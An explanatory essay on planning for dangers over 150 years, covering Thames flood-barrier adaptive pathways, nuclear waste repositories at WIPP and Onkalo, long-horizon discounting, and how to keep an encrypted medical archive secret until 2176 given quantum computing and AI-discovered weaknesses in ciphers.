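The result depends on which futures the analysts include. Without the last row of the table, the largest regret from waiting would be £4 billion, the same as for the revised plan. If both fast futures were left out, waiting would be the best policy. A computer can try every combination of the uncertainties on its list, but it can't add one that nobody thought of, and a list drawn up in 1876 would not have included nuclear weapons. Analysts can ask critics to look for a surprise that would make the policy fail, but this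 helps only if somebody can imagine the surprise.

Choosing by largest regret also hides a judgement about probability. It gives the worst row a decisive say, however unlikely that row is. If the fast-rise, growing-city future had one chance in a million, few people would spend billions on it. Analysts can bring this judgement into the open by working out how likely that future would have to be to change the decision. Call its probability p, and suppose that the other three futures are equally likely. In those three, the revised plan costs an average of £1 billion more than waiting, and in the worst future it costs £65 billion less. It is therefore cheaper on average if

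65p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/66, or about 1.5%

The same calculation shows that building the barrier now becomes the cheapest choice only if p is above about 74%. The revised plan is cheapest whether the chance is 10% or 50%, so the city only has to decide whether it is between 1.5% and 74%, a much easier question under deep uncertainty. If experts disagree about whether it is 1% or 2%, though, the method only identifies the disagreement they need to resolve.

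Robustness also costs money. If the sea rises slowly and the city shrinks, the revised plan costs three times as much as waiting. A government could not buy such protection against every imaginable danger and still fund schools and hospitals adequately. The extra cost makes most sense when the possible loss is very large or irreversible, and least when a forecast is reliable enough to act on.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

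The revised plan for the imaginary city is a simple adaptive pathway, a sequence of measures, each taken only when conditions make it necessary. Planners first set a standard, such as the worst flood the defences must hold back. They work out the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting that standard. Then they choose signposts, which are measurements to watch, and switch points, which are the values at which work on the next measure has to start.

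A switch point has to allow for construction time. Suppose a city's walls will be too low once the sea has risen 50 centimetres, and a new barrier takes 30 years to build. If the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, it will rise 30 centimetres during the work, so the city must start when the rise reaches 20 centimetres. If the sea is rising half as fast, the city can wait until 35 centimetres. Planners need to track how fast the sea is rising as well as how far it has risen.

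London has used this approach since 2012 in a plan called Thames Estuary 2100. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* describes a system of 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates. The Thames Barrier, the most important of them, is a row of steel gates in east London. The agency closes the gates when it expects a tide high enough to go over the walls upstream.

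As the sea rises, the agency will have to close the gates more often, and each closure leaves less time for maintenance. According to Brand and Haigh, the barrier can stay reliable only if closures average no more than 50 a year. The agency can reduce that number by raising the walls upstream, because it can then let higher tides through. It currently works to these deadlines:

| Deadline | What has to happen |
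|---|---|
| 2040 | Raise some walls downstream of the barrier by 30 to 60 cm; choose one of seven options for the barrier's future |
| 2050 | Raise some walls upstream by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working; raise the downstream walls by another 100 to 150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by up to another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with two sets of gates, and locks for ships |

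The plan fixes the heights of the walls but not the dates for building them. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency will build the same walls sooner. It therefore needs to know roughly when each height will be necessary, but it doesn't need to know in advance how high the sea will be in 2100. The seven options include upgrading the present barrier, storing flood water on marshes and building a new barrier further downstream. Until it chooses, the agency intends to secure the land for all of them, since someone might otherwise build houses on the only site suitable for one of them.

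The Environment Agency checks its signposts every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. Besides sea level, it tracks the number of people and homes at risk and the condition of the walls. The first full update, in 2023, brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050 and the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The agency had favoured two of the options, but in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* it reported that their costs and benefits had moved much closer to those of the others, so it kept all of them open.

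The dates may have to change again. On 6 August 2026 the agency added a summary of its 15-year review to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), its collection of documents about the plan. Later that month The Greenwich Wire (2026) reported a Financial Times story that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070. The officials expected the barrier to close 50 times a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

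If those figures are right, work on a new barrier would have to start between 2020 and 2030, and a decision in 2040 would be too late. Upgrading the existing barrier might take less time, and the agency says it is assessing both options. The monitoring did reveal the problem decades before the barrier becomes inadequate. But a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to act, and London may already have little time to spare.

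Adaptive pathways work best when a danger grows gradually and people can measure it. They suit sea level rise, which planners can see coming decades ahead, better than war, which may come with only days of warning. The approach also needs an institution that keeps measuring and a government that will pay to change course when a switch point is reached.

### Nuclear waste and passive safety

The opposite approach is passive safety, in which designers assume that nobody will maintain, guard or even remember what they have built. It suits dangers that outlast institutions or that nobody can go back and fix, such as an attacker later decrypting a message they have already copied. Nuclear waste is the best-developed case, because some of it stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

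Engineers put nuclear waste behind several barriers, such as a metal canister, a layer of clay and hundreds of metres of rock. They calculate how much would escape if a canister leaked, the climate changed or the ground moved. They seal the repository only if the calculated amount stays within legal limits without further human help. These calculations are projections, but they are about the behaviour of rock and metal, which change much more slowly and regularly than governments do.

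People can still drill into buried waste by accident. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, the US government buries waste from nuclear weapons production in a salt bed 655 metres underground. The rules require it to assess how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years. Scientists expected the undisturbed site to perform better than the rules required, so the main danger was that someone unaware of the waste would drill into it.

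*Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how 16 experts tried to estimate the risk that people would accidentally dig into the site. An outside committee chose them from nominees in fields such as physics, law, political science and futures research. The experts visited the site, received some training in giving probabilities and split into four teams of four. Over two months, each expert spent about two weeks helping to write descriptions of possible future societies. Specialists then asked them how likely each future was and how likely people in it would be to dig.

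The teams imagined technology advancing, collapsing or alternating between the two. In one future, northern Mexico and the southwestern United States formed a new country, and people remembered the waste only through local stories about buried treasure. The teams agreed that the United States was unlikely to control the site for all 10,000 years.

The teams' estimates differed widely. Two teams put the chance of any accidental intrusion in 10,000 years at about 1% to 7%, depending on which future they assumed. If the risk were constant, that would be between one in a million and one in 140,000 each year. The other two teams expected 0.86 and 0.93 boreholes per square mile, all within the first 300 to 500 years, after which they thought drilling for resources would stop. The underground works cover about half a square mile, so 0.9 boreholes per square mile implies an average of 0.45 boreholes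 there, or about a 36% chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.45)).

Hora and colleagues declined to combine the teams' figures because the teams had defined intrusions differently. They thought the descriptions of how people might break in were perhaps more valuable than the probabilities. That seems right, because nobody can check a probability over 10,000 years and no expert has a record of judging one-in-a-million risks. But the teams identified dangers that the rules had not required anyone to consider, such as dams, waste-injection wells and archaeologists.

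Regulators later replaced the experts' estimates of the drilling rate with a fixed rule. Rules issued in 1996 required the government to take the region's average rate of deep drilling over the past hundred years and assume that it would continue for 10,000 years. This gave about 47 boreholes per square kilometre, compared with about 0.35 from the two expert teams. Most of the difference comes from how long drilling is assumed to last, since 400 years at the regulators' rate would give only 1.9. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but the answer isn't stable. By the time of the government's 2019 application, an oil boom had raised the figure from 47 to about 99.

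Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016) argued in *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository* that proposals to bury plutonium from dismantled weapons at WIPP must address the risk of intrusion. The site had already released radioactive material in February 2014, only 15 years after it opened, when a drum burst underground because workers had packed it with an unsuitable absorbent. The experts had considered only accidental intrusion, so their low probabilities did not cover the site's total risk.

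A second panel, of 13 experts in two teams, designed markers to warn people away. Their ideas included fields of giant stone spikes, high earth banks, pictures of frightened faces and messages in several languages. One draft message included the line "This place is not a place of honor". But two of the four teams on the earlier panel had recommended considering no markers, because a monument might attract the curious. Someone who knows only that something is buried there may be more likely to dig than someone who knows nothing.

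*A method for specifying a human intrusion rate for performance assessments* describes how to combine the panels' judgements of how much drilling to expect, how likely the markers are to survive and how likely they are to deter people who see them. If the markers had an 80% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of deterring a driller, they would prevent 40% of intrusions. No experiment can test either probability over thousands of years. When the Environmental Protection Agency certified WIPP in 1998, it gave the markers no credit for reducing the risk.

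### Onkalo in Finland

Finland is about to become the first country to bury used reactor fuel permanently. The company Posiva announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) that the government had granted its repository, Onkalo, an operating licence on 22 October 2026. Posiva plans to seal the fuel in canisters of iron and copper and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026).

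Posiva had not started burying fuel by early December 2026. The nuclear regulator must first complete another inspection, and the company has not given a starting date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Even near-term dates have slipped, as the government originally asked for the regulator's opinion by the end of 2023 but received it in August 2026.

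Onkalo will need active care for about a century before it becomes passive. Posiva expects to bury about 3,300 canisters, at up to 60 a year, and to close the site in the 2120s. The licence runs only to the end of 2070, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports, and Posiva must submit a new safety assessment within ten years. After closure, the state will take responsibility for the fuel. If the schedule holds, Onkalo will have been sealed for around 50 years by 2176, but that depends on Finland continuing to pay for, inspect and guard the site.

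The drawback of sealing a repository is that digging up the fuel would be slow and expensive if future engineers found a fault in the design or a use for the fuel. French law requires the country's planned repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. Reversibility protects people from a mistake by the designers, but it exposes them for longer to neglect, war or theft. The right choice depends on whether a society trusts its present engineers more than the institutions it will have in a century.

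### What is a benefit in 2176 worth today?

Each of these plans requires spending now for benefits that mostly come later. Economists compare the two by discounting the later benefits. At 3% a year, the same rate as for the long-dated forecasting prizes, £1 in 150 years is worth £1/1.03¹⁵⁰ today, or about 1.2p. Preventing £20 billion of flood damage in 2176 is therefore worth about £240 million in 2026.

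Nobody knows the right rate for so long a period. It depends partly on how fast incomes will grow and partly on how much weight people should give to later generations, which is an ethical question. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty itself makes the distant future count for more. Suppose that the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. It would be a mistake to average these to 3% and discount at that. The correct sum works out the value of £1 at each rate and then averages the values:

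- at 1%, 1/1.01¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22.5p
- at 5%, 1/1.05¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.07p
- average: about 11.3p

The single rate that turns £1 in 150 years into 11.3p today is about 1.5%, because 1/1.0147¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.113. Almost all of the average comes from the 1% case. At 5% the distant future hardly counts, so it makes little difference whether the high rate is 5% or 10%. Low rates dominate here for the same reason that small yearly risks dominate in Tarsney's model of longtermism. The effective rate falls as the horizon lengthens:

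| Horizon | Value today of £1 | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 76p | 2.8% |
| 50 years | 35p | 2.1% |
| 150 years | 11p | 1.5% |
| 300 years | 2.5p | 1.2% |

Preventing the same £20 billion of damage in 2176 is now worth about £2.3 billion, more than nine times as much as at a 3% discount rate. A flood barrier or a safer repository could therefore be worth building even if it looked like a waste of money before. The change matters much less for a project that pays for itself within ten years.

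The result depends on the discount rate staying at either 1% or 5% throughout. If it switched at random between the two every year, high and low years would largely cancel, and the effective rate would be about 2.96% at every horizon. Real interest rates and growth rates tend to stay high or low for long periods, which supports Weitzman's argument, but nobody has enough data to say whether they stay that way for 150 years.

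The economist Christian Gollier pointed out a puzzle that arises when one asks how much £1 invested today would grow to, instead of what a future pound is worth today. At 1% it becomes £4.45 after 150 years, and at 5% it becomes £1,508. The average is £756, which corresponds to a steady return of 4.5%. The same uncertainty therefore seems to justify both a low rate and a high one. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman argued that the conflict disappears once the calculation includes how much people value extra money in each case. An extra pound matters less to descendants made rich by fast growth than to those left poorer by slow growth. With that correction, the effective rate again falls towards the lowest possible value, provided the uncertainty about growth is long-lasting.

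Some governments have adopted discount rates that fall over time. In 2003 the British Treasury told departments to discount at 3.5% for the first 30 years and then at gradually lower rates, reaching 2% for years 126 to 200. Under that schedule, £1 in 150 years is worth about 1.7p today. That is nearly three times its value at a constant 3.5%, but less than a sixth of its value in Weitzman's calculation with 1% and 5%.

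## Can a secret encrypted today stay secret until 2176?

Nobody can call back an encrypted file once an enemy has copied it, whereas engineers can strengthen a flood barrier that proves too low and, with enough effort, dig up nuclear waste. Suppose a health ministry encrypts the genetic and psychiatric records of a million patients in 2026 and promises to keep them closed for 150 years. A foreign intelligence service can copy the files now and wait until somebody finds a way to read them, which security engineers call "store now, decrypt later". In a December 2026 announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already doing this (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

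The ministry's files will become readable if anyone finds a way to break the cipher before 2176. If the chance of a break is 1% a year, the chance of one by then is 78%. To be 90% sure of secrecy, the ministry would need a yearly chance below about 0.07%, or one in 1,400. Nobody can measure a risk that small for ciphers that are only a few decades old.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Call x the number of years the secret has to last, y the number of years its owner needs to move to a better cipher, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the present one. The owner is in trouble if

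x + y > z

The formula includes y because the owner keeps encrypting files with the old cipher until the move is complete. Suppose the ministry finishes moving in 2030, so y is 4, and attackers can break the old cipher in 2040, so z is 14. A bank that moves at the same speed and needs to keep its payment records secret for five years is safe, because 5 + 4 is less than 14. The ministry is not safe, because 150 + 4 is more than 14, and the records it encrypted in 2026 would become readable 136 years too early.

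If the ministry uses the best cipher available from the start, y is zero and z must be at least 150 years. The inequality doesn't give a value for z, which is a forecast about future discoveries.

### What a quantum computer does to RSA

For RSA, one way of breaking the cipher is already known. In 1994 Peter Shor, then at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor quickly. His method looks for a cycle. To factor 33, for example, take the number 5, raise it to the powers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. The remainders are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, and then they repeat, so the cycle has ten steps. The fifth remainder, halfway through, is 23. One less is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 33, and one more is 24, which shares the factor 3. (Some starting numbers fail, and the solver then tries another.)

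The cycle for a 617-digit RSA key is far too long for an ordinary computer to step through. A quantum computer can be in a combination of a huge number of states, one for each power. Shor's algorithm makes these states interfere, as waves do, so that most of them cancel and a measurement reveals the length of the cycle. The work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length, so if the key is twice as long, the attack takes only about eight times as long. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects many websites and messages.

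Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that quantum computers large enough to break RSA encryption do not yet exist. But anyone who promises to keep RSA-encrypted files secret until 2176 is forecasting that nobody will build one in 150 years, and few engineers would make that forecast.

A large archive also needs a second kind of cipher, because RSA is too slow for big files. The ministry would encrypt the records with AES, the American standard since 2001, and use RSA only to send the AES key. The best quantum attack known on AES with a 256-bit key reduces the search from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2¹²⁸. At a trillion steps a second, that would take about 10 billion billion years. Like Rivest's figure for RSA-129, this estimate assumes that nobody finds a better method.

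### Equations with small errors

The main replacement for RSA is lattice cryptography, and much of it rests on a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Take two secret numbers, 12 and 31, and publish equations about them, keeping only remainders after dividing by 97:

- 5 × 12 + 8 × 31 leaves 17, but publish 18
- 13 × 12 + 3 × 31 leaves 55, but publish 54

Anyone who remembers school algebra could find the secret numbers if there were no errors. Errors of just 1 make the same algebra give 74 and 53, which are far from the correct values.

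An attacker can still solve this example by trying every pair. ML-KEM, the US standard for agreeing on a secret key, has at least 512 secret numbers, and no known method finds them in a feasible time. Lattice cryptography gets its name from the regular grid of points, or lattice, that the error-free results form. The attacker has to find the grid point nearest to the published numbers, which is easy in two dimensions but apparently very hard in hundreds.

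*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) distinguishes generic lattices from structured ones, whose extra algebraic patterns make them more efficient. ML-KEM and the digital signature standard ML-DSA both use structured lattices. Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already support ML-KEM. The best practical attacks ignore the patterns, so designers have assumed that the patterns don't help attackers.

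### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems tested several assumptions of this kind. OpenAI announced on 26 October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver must find values for a set of variables that satisfy every condition in a list. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. Some methods were faster than trying them all, but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

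OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic then released its own refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out smaller factors, it is 2 to the power of a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

The saving is tiny at any realistic size. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is still 97% of n for a million variables and 66% for 10³⁰. An attacker could write the search for a 256-bit AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would have many thousands of variables, and trying every key would be much faster. Fortnow also expects the method will never beat the programs people already use for such puzzles.

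The refutation therefore doesn't break any cipher, although some researchers have used it to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices. It matters more as a warning about z. For 27 years, theorists had derived many results from the hypothesis, and it was refuted with little public notice.

The bigger question of whether P equals NP remains open. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in time that grows moderately with their size, and NP is the class whose answers it can check that fast. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group. If P equals NP and somebody finds a practical method for solving NP problems, every cipher with a key much shorter than its messages could be broken, including AES and lattice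 encryption.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he believes P and NP differ and expects no proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months. Fortnow had admitted a month earlier that he "failed to imagine" in 2022 that AI would find proofs within five years. His forecast also covers much less than 150 years. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle the ministry's problem, because it would show only that some problems in NP are hard, and those may not include the ones behind RSA or ML-KEM.

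### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of lattice cryptography, and the fourth describes a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. For a fixed number of components, the attack's running time is about n^(log n), where n is the size of each component. Ignoring constants, such an attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps when n is 1,024 and 2¹²¹ when n is 2,048. For the same increase in n, an attack that took 2ⁿ steps would go from 2¹⁰²⁴ to 2²⁰⁴⁸.

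The formula describes what happens as the components grow, but ML-KEM's components are small. ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding components, and the attack performs poorly when there are more of them. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (a 302-digit number) quantum operations against even the weakest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly fewer operations but are still far beyond anyone's reach, so the panel found that neither standard is broken.

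CIRG also thinks it is reasonable to expect the attack to improve in the near future, but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. The ministry therefore has reason to avoid structured lattices where it can, although a web page that matters for only a week can keep using the standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthen the theory behind them. Encryption based on unstructured lattices is slower and needs longer keys, but that matters less for an archive whose files are rarely opened.

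NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. It told organisations to adopt these standards faster. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older ciphers.

### The weaknesses nobody has published

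A separate discovery is more worrying for files that enemies have already copied. On 2 December US agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in ciphers now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He would not name the ciphers or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Britain kept its target of moving the most important systems by the end of 2030.

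Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) added on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Outsiders can only guess which ciphers are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might work as a temporary substitute. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers may call a curve broken even when the attack is impractical. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic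 curves are affected.

If Valsorda is right, Mosca's z may have been close to zero for some systems before their owners knew it. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", so another government could have found them earlier and kept quiet, as Babbage did when he broke the Vigenère cipher. The public record may also become a worse guide to which systems are secure. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants to see any later findings first.

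### What the age of a cipher suggests

Under Gott's rule, something that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. RSA dates from 1977 and is 49 years old, so its chance of lasting until 2176 is 49/199, or about 25%. Encryption based on learning with errors is 21 years old, so its chance is 21/171, or about 12%.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. RSA ranks above lattice encryption here, but cryptographers would reverse that order for a secret that has to outlast the arrival of quantum computers. The numbers also don't account for the most important known fact about RSA, which is that Shor's algorithm breaks it.

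The starting date is also debatable. NIST published ML-KEM as a standard in 2024, and counting from then gives 2/152, or 1.3%. RSA users have had to keep lengthening their keys, so for anyone who relied on a 129-digit key in 1977, the cipher lasted 17 years. A cipher can also fail in secret, which makes its apparent age too high.

The rule also assumes that each of the next 150 years will test a cipher about as hard as each past year did. If AI brings 240 years of progress by 2176, as in the example based on MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, the figure for lattice encryption falls from 12% to 8%. A cipher can also fail after years of public study. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a cipher designed to resist quantum computers, in about an hour. Its underlying method was 11 years old, and NIST had kept SIKE as a candidate for a standard only weeks before.

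### More than one lock

The ministry can encrypt the archive with one cipher and then encrypt the result with another, using a separate key. An attacker then has to break both. If each cipher has a 50% chance of being broken by 2176 and the chances are independent, two layers reduce the risk to 25% and three to 12.5%.

The layers are never quite independent, because one discovery might defeat all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a discovery, and otherwise each layer independently has a 50% chance of being broken. The chance that three layers all fail is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125, or 30%. With ten layers, it is still about 20%. Choosing ciphers that rest on different mathematics therefore helps more than adding layers of the same kind.

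CIRG recommends such combinations, but the choice among official standards is narrow. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the two main US post-quantum standards belong to the same mathematical family, and that the backup for exchanging keys is unfinished. Some other ciphers suit an archive better than a phone or a website. Robert McEliece's 1978 cipher, which relies on error-correcting codes, has keys of up to about a million bytes, which is awkward for a website but adds very little to the size of an archive holding a million medical records.

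The ministry could also avoid public-key ciphers by keeping the AES key on paper in a vault and never sending it over a network. Shor's algorithm and attacks on lattices would then be useless to an enemy, and the records' secrecy would depend on AES and the vault. AES has a good record, but researchers are still learning about it. Anthropic reports that one of its models found a new attack on AES almost without human help, for about $100,000. Cryptographers use the word "attack" for any improvement on earlier methods, including those too slow to read a message.

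### Why re-encryption comes too late for old copies

Archivists could re-encrypt the files every ten years with the best cipher available. This works like an adaptive pathway and is sensible for the files in the archive, but it does not protect copies already stolen. If an enemy copies the files in 2030 and the ministry changes ciphers in 2040, the enemy can still read the 2030 copy once somebody breaks the old cipher, say in 2060.

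Re-encryption does protect against thieves who come later. If every cipher has a 1% chance of being broken each year, a copy stolen in 2030 has a 77% chance of becoming readable by 2176. If thieves first copy the records in 2100, under the cipher of that time, the chance is 53%. Replacing a cipher also exposes the records while they are briefly unencrypted, but archivists can avoid this by adding a new layer of encryption on top of the old ones.

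### The one-time pad as an archive

With a one-time pad, the ministry doesn't have to forecast advances in mathematics. It stores the encrypted archive in one building and the key, which is as long as the archive, in another. A thief who copies only one of them learns nothing about the records.

This design's weakness is the second building. An enemy who copies the encrypted files in 2026 and the key in 2150 can read everything. If a fire destroys either the files or the key, nobody can read the records again. The ministry could store extra copies of the key, but each copy gives a thief another chance to steal it.

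### Splitting the archive among custodians

Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, published a more flexible method in 1979. In a 3-of-5 scheme, five custodians each hold a share, and any three of them can recover the secret. Two custodians who combine their shares learn nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The ministry picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and draws the curve 7 + 3x + 2x². It gives each of the five custodians the height of the curve at one point. The heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points fix a curve of this shape, so any three custodians can work out its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three, for example, calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two heights are not enough to fix the curve, because infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real schemes use remainders after dividing by a prime, which makes every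 possible secret equally likely to someone who has only two of the custodians' numbers.

The ministry has to split the archive itself this way. If it splits only an AES key, an enemy who copies the encrypted files can ignore the custodians and wait for someone to break AES. Each share is as large as the archive, so the scheme takes five times the storage.

The custodians also have to renew their shares, because over 150 years a thief might collect three of them one at a time. They do this by adding a random curve that passes through zero at x = 0, such as 4x + x². The shares become 17, 33, 55, 83 and 117, the secret is still 7, and the custodians destroy the old shares. A thief who combines the first two old shares with the third new one gets 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 55 = 28 instead of 7.

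Suppose each custodian has an independent 10% chance per decade of letting its share leak, and everyone renews at the end of each decade. The chance that at least three of the five leak in the same decade is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9% a decade, or about 12% over 15 decades (1 − 0.9914¹⁵). Without renewal, each custodian would have a 79% chance of leaking its share at some point, and the chance of at least three leaking theirs would be about 94%.

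Custodians can also lose their shares. If each has a 10% chance per decade of losing its share, and the others replace lost shares at each renewal, the same arithmetic gives the risk that too few remain to recover the secret.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief reads the archive by 2176 | Chance that nobody can read it by 2176 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 72% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 72% |
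| 5 of 9 | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Requiring more shares makes theft harder and loss more likely, while adding custodians can reduce both risks. But these figures depend even more than those for layered ciphers on the assumption that failures are independent. If all five custodians are in one country, its government could order them to open the archive, and they may all run the same faulty software. A 1% chance per decade of an event that exposes every share at once raises the 150-year risk of theft from 12% to 24% for the 3-of-5 scheme and from 1.3% to 15% for the 5-of-9 scheme. Custodians in different countries, with different equipment, would be safer.

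If the ministry sends the shares over the internet under ordinary encryption, an enemy who records the traffic needs only to break that cipher later to read them. The messages that custodians exchange at each renewal have the same weakness. Every decade until 2176, couriers would have to carry those messages or deliver one-time pads in advance to encrypt them.

With secret sharing, the risk therefore lies in the institutions rather than the mathematics. The 10% figure is invented and would be much too low for some custodians. About half of listed companies disappear within a decade, and a company's buyer or liquidator might not know what its share of the secret is for. National archives and old universities look like better choices, though few of them have kept anything secret for 150 years.

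The bet on institutions has the advantage that people can often see it going wrong. If a custodian goes bankrupt or its country slides towards dictatorship, the others can renew early and leave it out. When a cipher fails, its users may not find out for years, and they can do nothing about the copies.

The ministry can also combine the two methods by encrypting the archive in layers before splitting it and giving the keys to a different group of custodians. If the layered encryption has a 30% chance of failing, the 3-of-5 scheme has a 24% chance, and the two failures are independent, there is about a 7% chance that a thief can get past both without stealing the keys.
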